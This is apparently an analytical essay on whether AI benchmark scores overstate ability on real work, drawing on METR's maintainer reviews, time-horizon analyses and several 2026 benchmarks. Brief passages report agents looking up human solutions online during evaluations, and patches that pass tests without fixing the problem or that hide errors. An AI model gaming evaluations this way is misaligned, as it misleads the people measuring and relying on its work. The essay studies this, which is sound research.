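Fable 5.2 had tools and o1 did not, so their scores on Humanity's Last Exam are not strictly comparable. But tools help too little to account for the 66-point rise. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with tools such as web search. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions.

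FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026. GPT-5.5 later reached about 75% and Fable 5 88%. GPT-6 Astra then scored 97.6%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

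The ARC Prize Foundation designed the ARC-AGI tests to be easy for people and hard for AI. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, compared with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI changed two settings for Astra to match normal use, which may explain some of the jump. Greg Kamradt of the foundation said that Astra took fewer actions than the foundation's human baseline on 96% of levels.

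These benchmark builders tried to find tasks that AI could not do, but FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 did not stay difficult. All this is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI looks good because builders choose easy tasks.

### Large programs and unsolved problems

A builder can also make a benchmark hard without filtering it against any model. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode, models rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy, and the task gets harder as the program gets bigger. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests that the rebuilt program must pass, so a model cannot pass by storing the right outputs.

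Adamczewski said on Epoch AI's podcast that he set out to make a very hard benchmark, but models could do many of the early tasks before it was finished. He had tried to allow for AI progress but still underestimated it.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The run took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Strictly speaking, the model did not solve the task, because its version failed one of 2,001 tests, on an obscure command for editing dates.

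The 25 programs include well-known open-source software, and models have probably seen some of the original code in training. Epoch AI checked for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on some they did seem to remember. Memorisation may help, but it does not appear to be the main reason for their success. MirrorCode was not completely saturated at release, when Opus 4.7 led with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, and every model failed on the most complex programs.

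Adamczewski credits these results to the precise specification. The model can compare its version with the original at any point, so it can estimate how much work is left and keep going for days. If he is right, a precise specification makes a task easier to grade and also easier for AI to do, even when the task is enormous. A weeks-long project without a finished program to copy would lack this advantage.

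Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) explains that FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of problems mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. The selection is therefore against humans, whose score is zero by construction, which is the reverse of the bias Kwa and colleagues criticize in comparisons with humans. A correct answer is also valuable in itself, because some mathematician wanted to know it, so there is no need to argue about whether the test represents real work.

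Suitable problems are rare. Each contributor has to write a program that can recognise a solution nobody has seen. This works for a question like "Find an object with these properties", because a program can check the properties, but not for "Find a better way to think about this subject". Greg Burnham, who reviews the problems, calls the requirements "admittedly somewhat unnatural". He says the bottleneck is coming up with a problem, and he doubts that AI systems are good at finding ones that qualify.

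AI also solved famous open problems outside benchmarks in 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The result includes the original Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The paper also cites formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. The models could not have memorised these solutions, because none existed when they were trained.

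### Hard, but still checkable

These results refute one version of the thesis, that benchmark scores are high because the tasks are easy. They also show that a benchmark can understate what AI can do. In the first section's hypothetical example, AI initially succeeded at 19% of a line of work, but the same AI could easily have scored 8% on a filtered exam.

But nearly all of AI's gains here were on tasks that were precisely specified and checkable. The exam questions have answer keys, the rebuilt programs can be compared with the originals, and a conjecture specifies exactly what a proof must establish. Phan and colleagues anticipated this limit, writing that a high score on their exam would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but would not by itself show that AI could do research autonomously.

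The level-gap formula shows how much this leaves open. If a benchmark contains only clean tasks and AI succeeds at all clean tasks, the level gap becomes

(1 − w_clean) × (1 − s_messy),

or the share of work that is messy times the failure rate on it. For a job that is 70% messy, the gap is 7 points if AI succeeds at 90% of the messy tasks and 63 points if it succeeds at 10%. The benchmark score is 100% in both cases. Adding harder clean tasks would not help to distinguish them.

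ARC-AGI-3 is a partial exception, because the player does not know the goal at the start, and an unclear goal is one thing that makes a task messy. Still, each game has a fixed goal to discover, unlike work for a client who has not decided what they want, and the software registers when the player reaches it.

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is also evidence that AI can succeed at tasks a program can't check. Epoch AI points out that the official judges graded AI systems' written proofs by the same criteria as the students', and Google's system earned a gold medal. Mathematicians largely agree on what a correct proof is, though, so the result is weaker evidence of progress on vague tasks than on tasks that are merely hard to grade automatically.

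A low score on a benchmark may only mean that its builders chose harder tasks. One generation of models scored over 90% on MMLU but 8% on Humanity's Last Exam. The same problem arises when comparing mathematics with office work. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which Artificial Analysis classes as knowledge work, and the Remote Labor Index, which uses paid freelance projects, is also far from saturated. AI might be worse at office work than at mathematics, or the office work tests might just have harder tasks.

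Kelly and colleagues provide more direct evidence that AI's abilities are uneven. Their benchmark has 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently, over repeated runs and four related versions of each question, the average fell to 85.8%. The team chose questions partly because a leading model's failure on them would be surprising, so the test may exaggerate how common such failures are. Even so, models that succeed on very hard questions are evidently not always reliable on easy ones.

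Benchmark developers could make the next hard tests messier. Epoch AI suggests submitting AI's work to people who already judge such work for a living, for instance to see whether an AI system can publish a law review article or win a short-story contest. This would be slower and more expensive than an exam, and the judges would sometimes disagree, but the tests would measure AI on work that Humanity's Last Exam excluded because nobody could write an answer key for it.

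## Code that passes the tests, reviewed by project maintainers

The maintainers of a software project already judge its code. In two studies, METR had people review patches (code changes) that AI agents had written and an automated grader had already scored. The task and the patch stay the same and only the judge changes, so the studies show how much a benchmark score depends on its grader.

The first section's arithmetic covered only differences in the mix of tasks. Here the mix is the same but the standard of success differs, so a gap caused by the grader would add to any gap caused by the choice of tasks.

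### Eighteen issues, August 2025

In METR's August 2025 *Research Update*, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR graded the agent's code automatically, using the tests the developers had written for their own changes. The agent could not see these tests, and METR discarded runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

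The agent passed all the tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then picked one run per issue at random and reviewed 15 of the 18 runs by hand. They judged that none of the 15 patches, including the four that had passed the tests, could be merged without substantial extra work. The reviewers looked for five kinds of problem, and a patch could have several.

| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
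|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every patch had at least three of the five problems. As expected, faults in the core function were much rarer in patches that passed the tests, but the other problems were about as common in those patches as in the ones that failed. Four patches are very few to compare, but the pattern suggests that the tests measured whether the core function worked and little else.

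To resolve one stdlib-js issue, an agent had to write a function that extracts part of a text by counting visible characters. Computers store some emoji, such as a family of four, as several characters joined together, and the function must not split them. The agent's function passed all 26 tests, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human version. But the agent had ignored an existing library function for counting visible characters and added redundant checks on the inputs. The patch also lacked adequate tests and documentation and broke formatting rules. METR estimated that a person could fix all this in 15 minutes.

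The four patches that passed the tests would take an estimated 26 minutes each to repair, on average, a third of the 1.3 hours that the average issue had taken its developer. An unmergeable patch can therefore still contain most of the work. Whether it saves time also depends on how long people spend instructing the agent and checking its code, and in an earlier METR trial experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. METR calls the repair times very rough because its staff estimated them by comparing each patch with the human one, without involving the original developers.

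The finding that none of the four passing patches was mergeable is weaker than it sounds. If 40% of all passing patches were good enough to merge, a random sample of four would have about a 13% chance of containing none (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). Both projects are also large and mature, with stricter documentation and testing rules than most software projects. METR needed a larger sample and reviews by actual maintainers.

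### Four maintainers and 296 patches, March 2026

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), Parker Whitfill and colleagues at METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx, a documentation tool, and pytest, a testing tool. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Five models wrote the patches, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025).

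METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from AI, though some may have guessed from the style. It asked them to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. The projects' automatic checks could not run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favours the AI because the agent's tests were often inadequate in the first study.

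The main results are based on patches that had passed the automated grader. METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected all the others, which is questionable because OpenAI found that some SWE-bench Verified tests reject correct fixes. METR checked 31 failing patches, covering 27 tasks, and found one task where the tests had rejected valid work. It didn't choose these patches at random, but correcting for an error rate of that size hardly changes the results.

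### Adjusting for the human baseline

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches without knowing these were the official solutions. They accepted only 68%, although the projects had merged all 47. On average they rated a human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many rejections were probably about final details on which maintainers differ.

The maintainers accept only about 68% of human patches that had already been accepted once, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to avoid holding AI to an unfair standard. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, passes the tests on 66, and has 34 patches accepted. The raw gap between its test score and its acceptance rate is 32 points. Dividing 34 by 0.68 gives an adjusted acceptance rate of 50%, which means the model's patches are accepted half as often as human ones. The test score stays at 66% because all the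 human patches pass the tests, so the adjusted gap is 16 points.

Across the five models, the average level gap was 24.2 points after this adjustment, with a standard error of 2.7, and 34.9 points before it. These two figures are enough to recover the averages behind them. If T is the average test score and M the average acceptance rate, then

T − M = 34.9 and T − M / 0.68 = 24.2,

which makes T about 58% and M about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The maintainers therefore accepted roughly 39% of the patches that had passed the tests, which the adjustment raises to 58%. Press reports use both versions. According to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*, maintainers rejected between half and two-thirds of passing patches, depending on the model, which fits the raw figures. METR's own summary, that maintainers would turn down "roughly half", allows for the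 human baseline.

The baseline is the least certain part of the calculation. Because it comes from only 47 human patches, the 68% acceptance rate has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's standard error does not include. If the true rate were 55%, the level gap would be about 16 points, and if it were 81%, about 30. The gap would disappear only if maintainers accepted just 39% of human patches. It is therefore safe to conclude that the tests are more lenient than the maintainers, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

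Other errors could push the result either way. Some maintainers may have recognised human patches from their own projects, which would raise the baseline and exaggerate the gap. But dividing by 0.68 assumes that the maintainers' inconsistency only led them to reject good patches. If they also accepted some bad ones, the AI's adjusted rate is too high.

Maintainers also approve real changes without good evidence that they work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which examines speed fixes written by coding agents, reports that the tests merged with most of these fixes also pass on the unfixed code, so they cannot show that the fix made anything faster. Maintainer approval is closer to real use than automated grading, but it doesn't guarantee quality.

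### Why working code gets rejected

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches had poor code quality, meaning they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else in the program, and a third group failed to fix the reported problem even though they passed its tests. This third group matters most for the benchmark because it is meant to measure whether code works, and these patches don't.

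METR tested whether maintainers were mostly rejecting nearly finished patches over minor problems by counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this threshold. The AI's adjusted scores were still about half as high as its test scores, so minor objections cannot explain most of the gap.

The reasons for rejection changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. They accepted Claude Opus 4's patches only slightly more often than 3.7 Sonnet's, but on many tasks where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, they objected only to the quality of Opus 4's code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker in this respect than the Anthropic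 models. A merge rate counts all rejections equally, so it doesn't show when a model moves from failing the tests to falling short only on code quality.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later benchmark, describes a quality problem that no ordinary test would catch. In one task, the model must send every warning in a program through one new function. Some warnings run to several lines, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. Users see the same text. But if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. The project's maintainer treated this as a reason to refuse the patch.

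If a company merges code that passes the tests but that maintainers would reject, the harm, if any, comes later. How much the gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' approval rate matters therefore depends on the project. The maintainers' standard is the relevant one for a library that thousands of people will maintain for decades, but someone writing a script to use once might care only about the tests.

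### Whether the gap is growing

METR also fitted straight lines to the scores by release date. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted acceptance rate (standard error 5.5). The difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%, and METR treats it as only suggestive. The result varies a good deal with the choice of models and projects.

| Patches included | Level gap, points (standard error) | Trend gap, points a year (standard error) |
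|---|---|---|
| All | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Leading models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The second row leaves out GPT-5, the only model that did not lead the benchmark when it was released. Removing it cuts the trend gap by more than half and leaves the gap indistinguishable from zero. In scikit-learn the trend gap is negative, meaning acceptance rose faster than test scores, though this too could be chance. The level gap is positive in every row. Its size varies widely between projects, but Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the differences may reflect the individual reviewers as much as the projects. Django, which supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified, had no reviewers.

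Even if METR's trend gap of 9.6 points a year is real, it could have arisen because there were more passing patches to reject, not because code quality had fallen behind. Of the 95 tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on about 30 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 15 months later, on about 63, a rise of roughly 28 points a year. If maintainers had accepted the same 58% of passing patches from every model, the adjusted acceptance rate would have risen by about 16 points a year, leaving a trend gap of 12, slightly larger than METR's. As in the first section's example, this kind of widening ends once scores approach their maximum.

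*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and concludes from the same data that models had not improved at programming for over a year. Its argument is that a flat line predicted each model's merge rate from the other four better than a rising line did, with an average squared error of 0.0100 against 0.0129. But those errors correspond to typical misses of about 10 and 11 percentage points, a trivial difference with only five models. Some commenters objected that METR had mixed flagship models with cheaper ones and that the newest models, reputedly much better, were missing. The post also ignores the improvement among rejected patches, many of which went from failing the tests to having only quality problems.

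*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek R1 with V3.2, on an older subset of SWE-bench. The later models solved more tasks. Instead of human reviewers, the study used two programs that scan code for security and maintenance problems. On tasks that both generations solved, these programs found no reliable difference in quality. One would expect this result if maintainers accepted the same share of passing patches from both generations. But one of the programs found no difference at all within most pairs of patches, so the tools may be too crude for repairs this small, and neither was designed to predict whether a maintainer would merge a patch.

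The gap is larger when measured in time horizons, but the data show no usable trend. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when tests judge the code, and about 8 minutes when maintainers do. Both estimates are shaky because SWE-bench Verified contains few very short or very long tasks. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, co-author Joel Becker remarked that AI capabilities double every three to six months and so quickly close even tenfold gaps. At that rate, a model would need 8 to 16 months to get from 8 minutes to 50. This assumes that the horizon judged by maintainers grows as fast as the one judged by tests, and METR's data are far too noisy to check that.

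### What better instructions might change

METR says it is not claiming that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually hears what is wrong and tries again, so METR says the study doesn't compare AI with people on equal terms. It thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models, and objects only to reading a score of 60% as the share of real issues that an agent can resolve.

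The point about instructions is strong, because an agent that hasn't been told a project's conventions may break them even if it is able to follow them. But the first study's agent was told to test its solution and run the project's style checks, and most of its patches still had formatting problems and inadequate tests. That agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, in a basic setup, so its failure is weak evidence of what later models can do.

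FrontierCode is a better guide, because it gives models written guidelines on testing and style. Its developer, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had maintainers of 36 projects write the tasks and decide what would stop them from merging a patch. A patch with any of these faults scores zero, and the others earn points for quality. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score at launch in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores imply roughly 87% on the 50 easiest.

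With a newer model and written guidelines, an agent can often meet maintainers' standards on the easier tasks. Low scores on the hard tasks are difficult to interpret because a patch can score zero for a bug as well as for bad style. Some launch scores may also be too high. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a revised version of the benchmark gives zero to runs that looked up solutions online.

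### Evidence from newer models

The newest model in METR's March study dates from autumn 2025, and the list of publications in METR's *Notes* included no repeat of the review as of mid-November 2026. Other researchers have studied newer models but did not ask maintainers whether they would merge each patch.

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 6,728 patches that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, from 18 models including GPT-6 Astra. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer. Tests made up 61% of the extra edits and documentation another 13%, so most of the extra material may not be the wordiness that METR's maintainers complained about. About four in five patches edited a test file, whereas METR's reviewers had found the tests inadequate in 14 of the 15 patches from August 2025. To check the tests' quality,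 Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in the repaired programs. The agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 77% for the benchmark's own tests.

They also removed each block of changed code in turn and reran the benchmark's tests to see whether the repair still worked. By this measure, 88.7% of the agents' code was necessary, slightly more than the developers' 86.4%. The developers scored higher when code was counted as necessary if it reproduced behaviour in the human patch, but that standard naturally favours them. By either measure, the agents' code was not obviously bloated. Their unnecessary code could still worry a maintainer, since most of it changed how the program behaved, for example by hiding an error the program used to report. Models with higher test scores did not write less unnecessary code.

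*Senior SWE-Bench* comes closest to METR's comparison because it reports two success rates for the same tasks. The data company Snorkel AI released it in July 2026 with researchers at Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Its 100 tasks come from 12 projects and have deliberately incomplete instructions, like those a senior engineer might receive. Claude Fable 5.1 leads with a basic success rate of 57.9%, but only 34.7% of its attempts also count as "tasteful". An AI judge assesses taste, including whether a patch fits the existing code and is no larger than necessary.

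The difference is 23 points, and 60% of the successful solutions are tasteful, close to METR's 58%. The match is partly a coincidence, since the tasks are harder and Snorkel AI does not adjust for how often human work would fail the same judge. Still, it suggests that a sizeable level gap persists in models a year newer than those METR tested. The previous leader, Claude Fable 5, had a tasteful rate of 29.1%, so models are also improving by the stricter standard.

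## METR's time-horizon tasks: clean work against messy work

In 2025, METR rated its own tasks for messiness and checked whether AI models did worse on the messier ones (a level gap) and whether they improved more slowly on them (a trend gap). The results depend on METR's measure of progress, the time horizon.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to pick which of four file names is a shell script, a file of commands. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip.

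METR's staff timed themselves on the shortest tasks. For the rest, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and paid them bonuses for success and speed. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. The researchers had to estimate the time for 21 tasks. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times.

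Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to this relationship:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the model's predicted chance of success and t is the task's human time. The fit gives h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the time horizon. β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

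OpenAI's o1, for example, had a time horizon of 39 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 for these tasks. With that value, o1 should succeed 80% of the time on a task of about eight minutes, 50% on a 39-minute task, 35% on a 78-minute task and 10% on an eight-hour task. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio in their data, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

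The longest time horizon of any model rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days. These figures are how long the tasks take people, and an AI agent that can do a two-hour task usually finishes it several times faster.

GPT-5's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, was 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length must explain the difference, and messiness is an obvious candidate.

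### Clean by design

METR designed its tasks to be "self-contained and well-specified", with success criteria that a program can check. It did this partly for fairness, since neither the AI nor the contractor has seen the project before. METR acknowledges that the tasks are therefore much "cleaner" than most paid work.

Kwa and colleagues list the differences in more detail. Automatic scoring restricts the form of an answer, which makes tasks less open-ended and less dependent on judgement. No task requires working with or against another independent agent. Few tasks involve a scarce resource, and few can be ruined by a single mistake. The environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it.

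### The 16 messiness factors

To find out how much this matters, two contractors and a researcher scored the tasks that take a minute or longer against 16 factors, each worth one point.

| Aspect of the task | Factors that make it messier |
|---|---|
| Origin | It comes from real work and nobody has simplified it; it has an unusual feature that makes it much harder |
| Mistakes and resources | It uses up something scarce; it is hard to restart; a permanent mistake is fairly likely |
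| Surroundings | They change on their own; they make it hard to tell what the agent's actions caused; an opponent exploits weaknesses; the work needs real-time coordination |
| Judging success | A person has to help score it; the scoring rules are partly hidden; the result must be useful in ways the instructions leave out; the agent has no ready way to check its work |
| Demands on the agent | It must find out things it could not know beforehand; it must modify itself or build its own tools; it must permanently improve its own abilities |

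Suppose an agent has to train a small language model to a stated level of accuracy. A model that reaches this level but takes a minute to produce each fragment of a word is useless, and the agent has to realise this without being told. Or suppose the agent has to speed up a network of computers that sometimes slows down for unrelated reasons. If performance drops after a change, the agent can't easily tell whether the change caused it.

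The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15.

Models did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict. Each extra point on the messiness score was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that length did not.

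This penalty can be converted into task length. With a β of 0.6, doubling the length of a task near a model's horizon lowers the model's success rate by about 15 percentage points, so one point of messiness lowers it about as much as making the task 45% longer. If the same rate held beyond the range METR tested, the least messy research paper, with a score of 9, would be as hard for AI as an average METR task that takes people about nine times as long. That is a "messiness tax" of one ninth, or a delay of about 21 months at the 2019–2025 pace. The calculation is rough because the factors surely don't all matter equally.

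The penalty may also be too large. Kwa and colleagues say they chose factors partly because these seemed likely to be hard for the models of the time, so the penalty might not apply to much older or newer models. The filtering behind Humanity's Last Exam was similar.

In one case, making a task messier improved o1's performance. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and removed the name of the relevant report from the question. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned the "AR report", but the file was called the "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing, and guessed. Without the hint, it searched more widely.

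Still, the general pattern fits what the researchers saw in records of the agents' work. Agents had trouble when they got no clear feedback, and they often failed to look for information they needed. In one task, the instructions gave the location of a software manual, but agents typically guessed at the commands and opened the manual only after getting an error.

### Whether messy tasks improve more slowly

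Kwa and colleagues also split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner group and compared success rates from January 2023 to May 2025. On tasks under an hour long, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups. Models did worse on the messier tasks throughout, but their progress on them was not clearly slower and did not level off.

So the data show that AI does worse on messy tasks than on clean ones, but not that it is obviously improving more slowly on them. Slower improvement would push back forecast dates far more than lower performance would. Starting from o1's time horizon of 39 minutes, AI needs eight doublings to reach tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours. At 218 days per doubling, that takes 4.8 years. If horizons on real work are half as long as on the benchmark but grow equally fast, Kwa and colleagues calculate a delay of 0.6 years. If horizons on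 real work start at the same length but take twice as long to double, the delay is 4.8 years.

However, equal gains in percentage points can reflect unequal growth in time horizons, because the logistic curve is steepest in the middle. Suppose success on the cleaner group had risen from 50% to 90%. With a β of 0.6, that is 3.7 doublings of the horizon. On the messier group, a rise from 20% to 60% would be only 3.0 doublings, while a rise from 10% to 50% would again be 3.7. METR's result is therefore evidence against a large trend gap within its own tasks, but it does not rule out a modest one.

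The more serious problem is that even the messier tasks are cleaner than most jobs. No task scored above 8, so the comparison is weak evidence about work that would score 12. Some factors can hardly have been tested. Every task had automatic scoring, for instance, so the ratings can't show what happens when success depends on a person's judgement. METR later addressed that question with maintainer reviews but could not establish a trend. Kwa and colleagues accept that progress might be meaningfully slower on the tasks that make up a software engineer's job.

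If Wei's "verifier's law" is right, AI should improve faster on clean tasks than on messy ones as companies do more training on checkable results. Kwa and colleagues suggest that such training may explain why horizons have grown faster since 2024. Much of their comparison covers an earlier period, and it ends in May 2025, so it could also have missed a gap that opened later.

### Contractors and maintainers

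A task can also be hard because the person doing it lacks context that colleagues take for granted. Kwa and colleagues tested this with five recent issues from one of METR's own software projects. The project's maintainers scored each solution as they would a colleague's pull request, so the issues did not have to be automatically checkable.

Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Three jobs took a maintainer five minutes each, but took contractors 69, 81 and 93 minutes. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's code still needed changes before anyone could merge it.

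The AI models' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. For example, writing simple comments in ten files took contractors 93 minutes and maintainers five. A model with o1's horizon should succeed about 86% of the time on a five-minute task and about 32% of the time on a 93-minute task. o1 failed all eight attempts at this job, and the other two models had only occasional partial success at best.

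Contractors often didn't know the project's tools and had to look them up. The models didn't have this problem, but they had trouble with the wider context of the code.

On these figures, a model with a two-hour horizon can do work that would take an experienced maintainer roughly 7 to 24 minutes. METR therefore advises readers to treat its two-hour tasks as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. The exact ratio is very uncertain because it comes from only four comparisons on one project. METR's contractors were also highly skilled, so an average programmer new to the project might have taken even longer.

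The experiment covers only one date, so it can't show whether the gap is growing. Kwa and colleagues suggest how it could close. New employees often become productive after about a month, once they have learned how the organisation works. An AI system with a one-month horizon might be able to learn this in the same way, and it could then do work that depends on context as well as work that doesn't. If so, progress on real jobs could for a time be faster than progress on METR's tasks.

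### Time horizons in other domains

In July 2025, METR estimated time horizons for existing benchmarks in other fields. On science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these doubled every two to six months. On tasks that involve using websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, which put computer use about two years behind.

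METR found exponential or slightly faster growth in time horizons in every field where it could estimate a trend. This is good evidence that software is not a special case. But the estimates are rough, because many benchmarks had no timed human attempts and some published only an overall score. For those, METR assumed that success fell with task length in the same way as on its own tasks.

The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. At that rate a horizon grows by about half in a year, whereas one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. Driving was also the only case that METR did not take from a benchmark. One would expect slower progress in driving if benchmarks exaggerated the pace of progress, but driving differs from office work in many other ways, and METR had to measure it differently.

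METR expects benchmarks in any field to be easier than the corresponding real work, but says it does not know whether the gap is a constant factor or whether AI improves at different rates on the two. It also suggests that people may build benchmarks for fields where they expect progress soon. If so, the similar growth rates could partly reflect the choice of fields.

### Whether human time measures difficulty

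A time horizon is only meaningful if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR found benchmarks where a plausible stand-in for human time, such as video length, did not predict difficulty for AI well. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, mainly because long videos are not much harder for it than short ones. METR left these benchmarks out of its main comparison.

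Some critics, such as Gregory Lewis in his August 2026 essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, reject the idea of a single scale. Evidence for this view comes from a study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, cited in Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, in which human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If that is right, it may not make sense to ask how long AI's time horizon is on messy work, or how fast it is growing.

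Nguyen and Fithian find that the time a task takes humans predicts AI success well overall on METR's software tasks. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, fitting a flexible curve to the relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, which METR had assumed was a straight line. Their curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

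Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential trend. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, the rescaled results almost exactly matched METR's chart. The chart may therefore be a good record of ability on METR's tasks even where the minutes are misleading. The flat stretch mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era, but Nguyen and Fithian warn that there could be other flat stretches among tasks longer than those METR has tested.

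### How few tasks carry the result

Only tasks near a model's horizon help much to locate it, and METR has few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by the LessWrong user shash42, objects to drawing large conclusions about AI progress from "just 14 samples". Its main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR gave a horizon of 59 minutes. The model succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, which might suggest a longer horizon, but it failed every task of two to four hours, and those failures pulled the whole curve down.

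Kwa and colleagues respond to this kind of worry that the errors are largely shared across models. If METR had picked tasks that were unusually easy for their length, every model's horizon would be too long, but the growth rate would change little. They therefore trust the trend more than any single model's estimated horizon.
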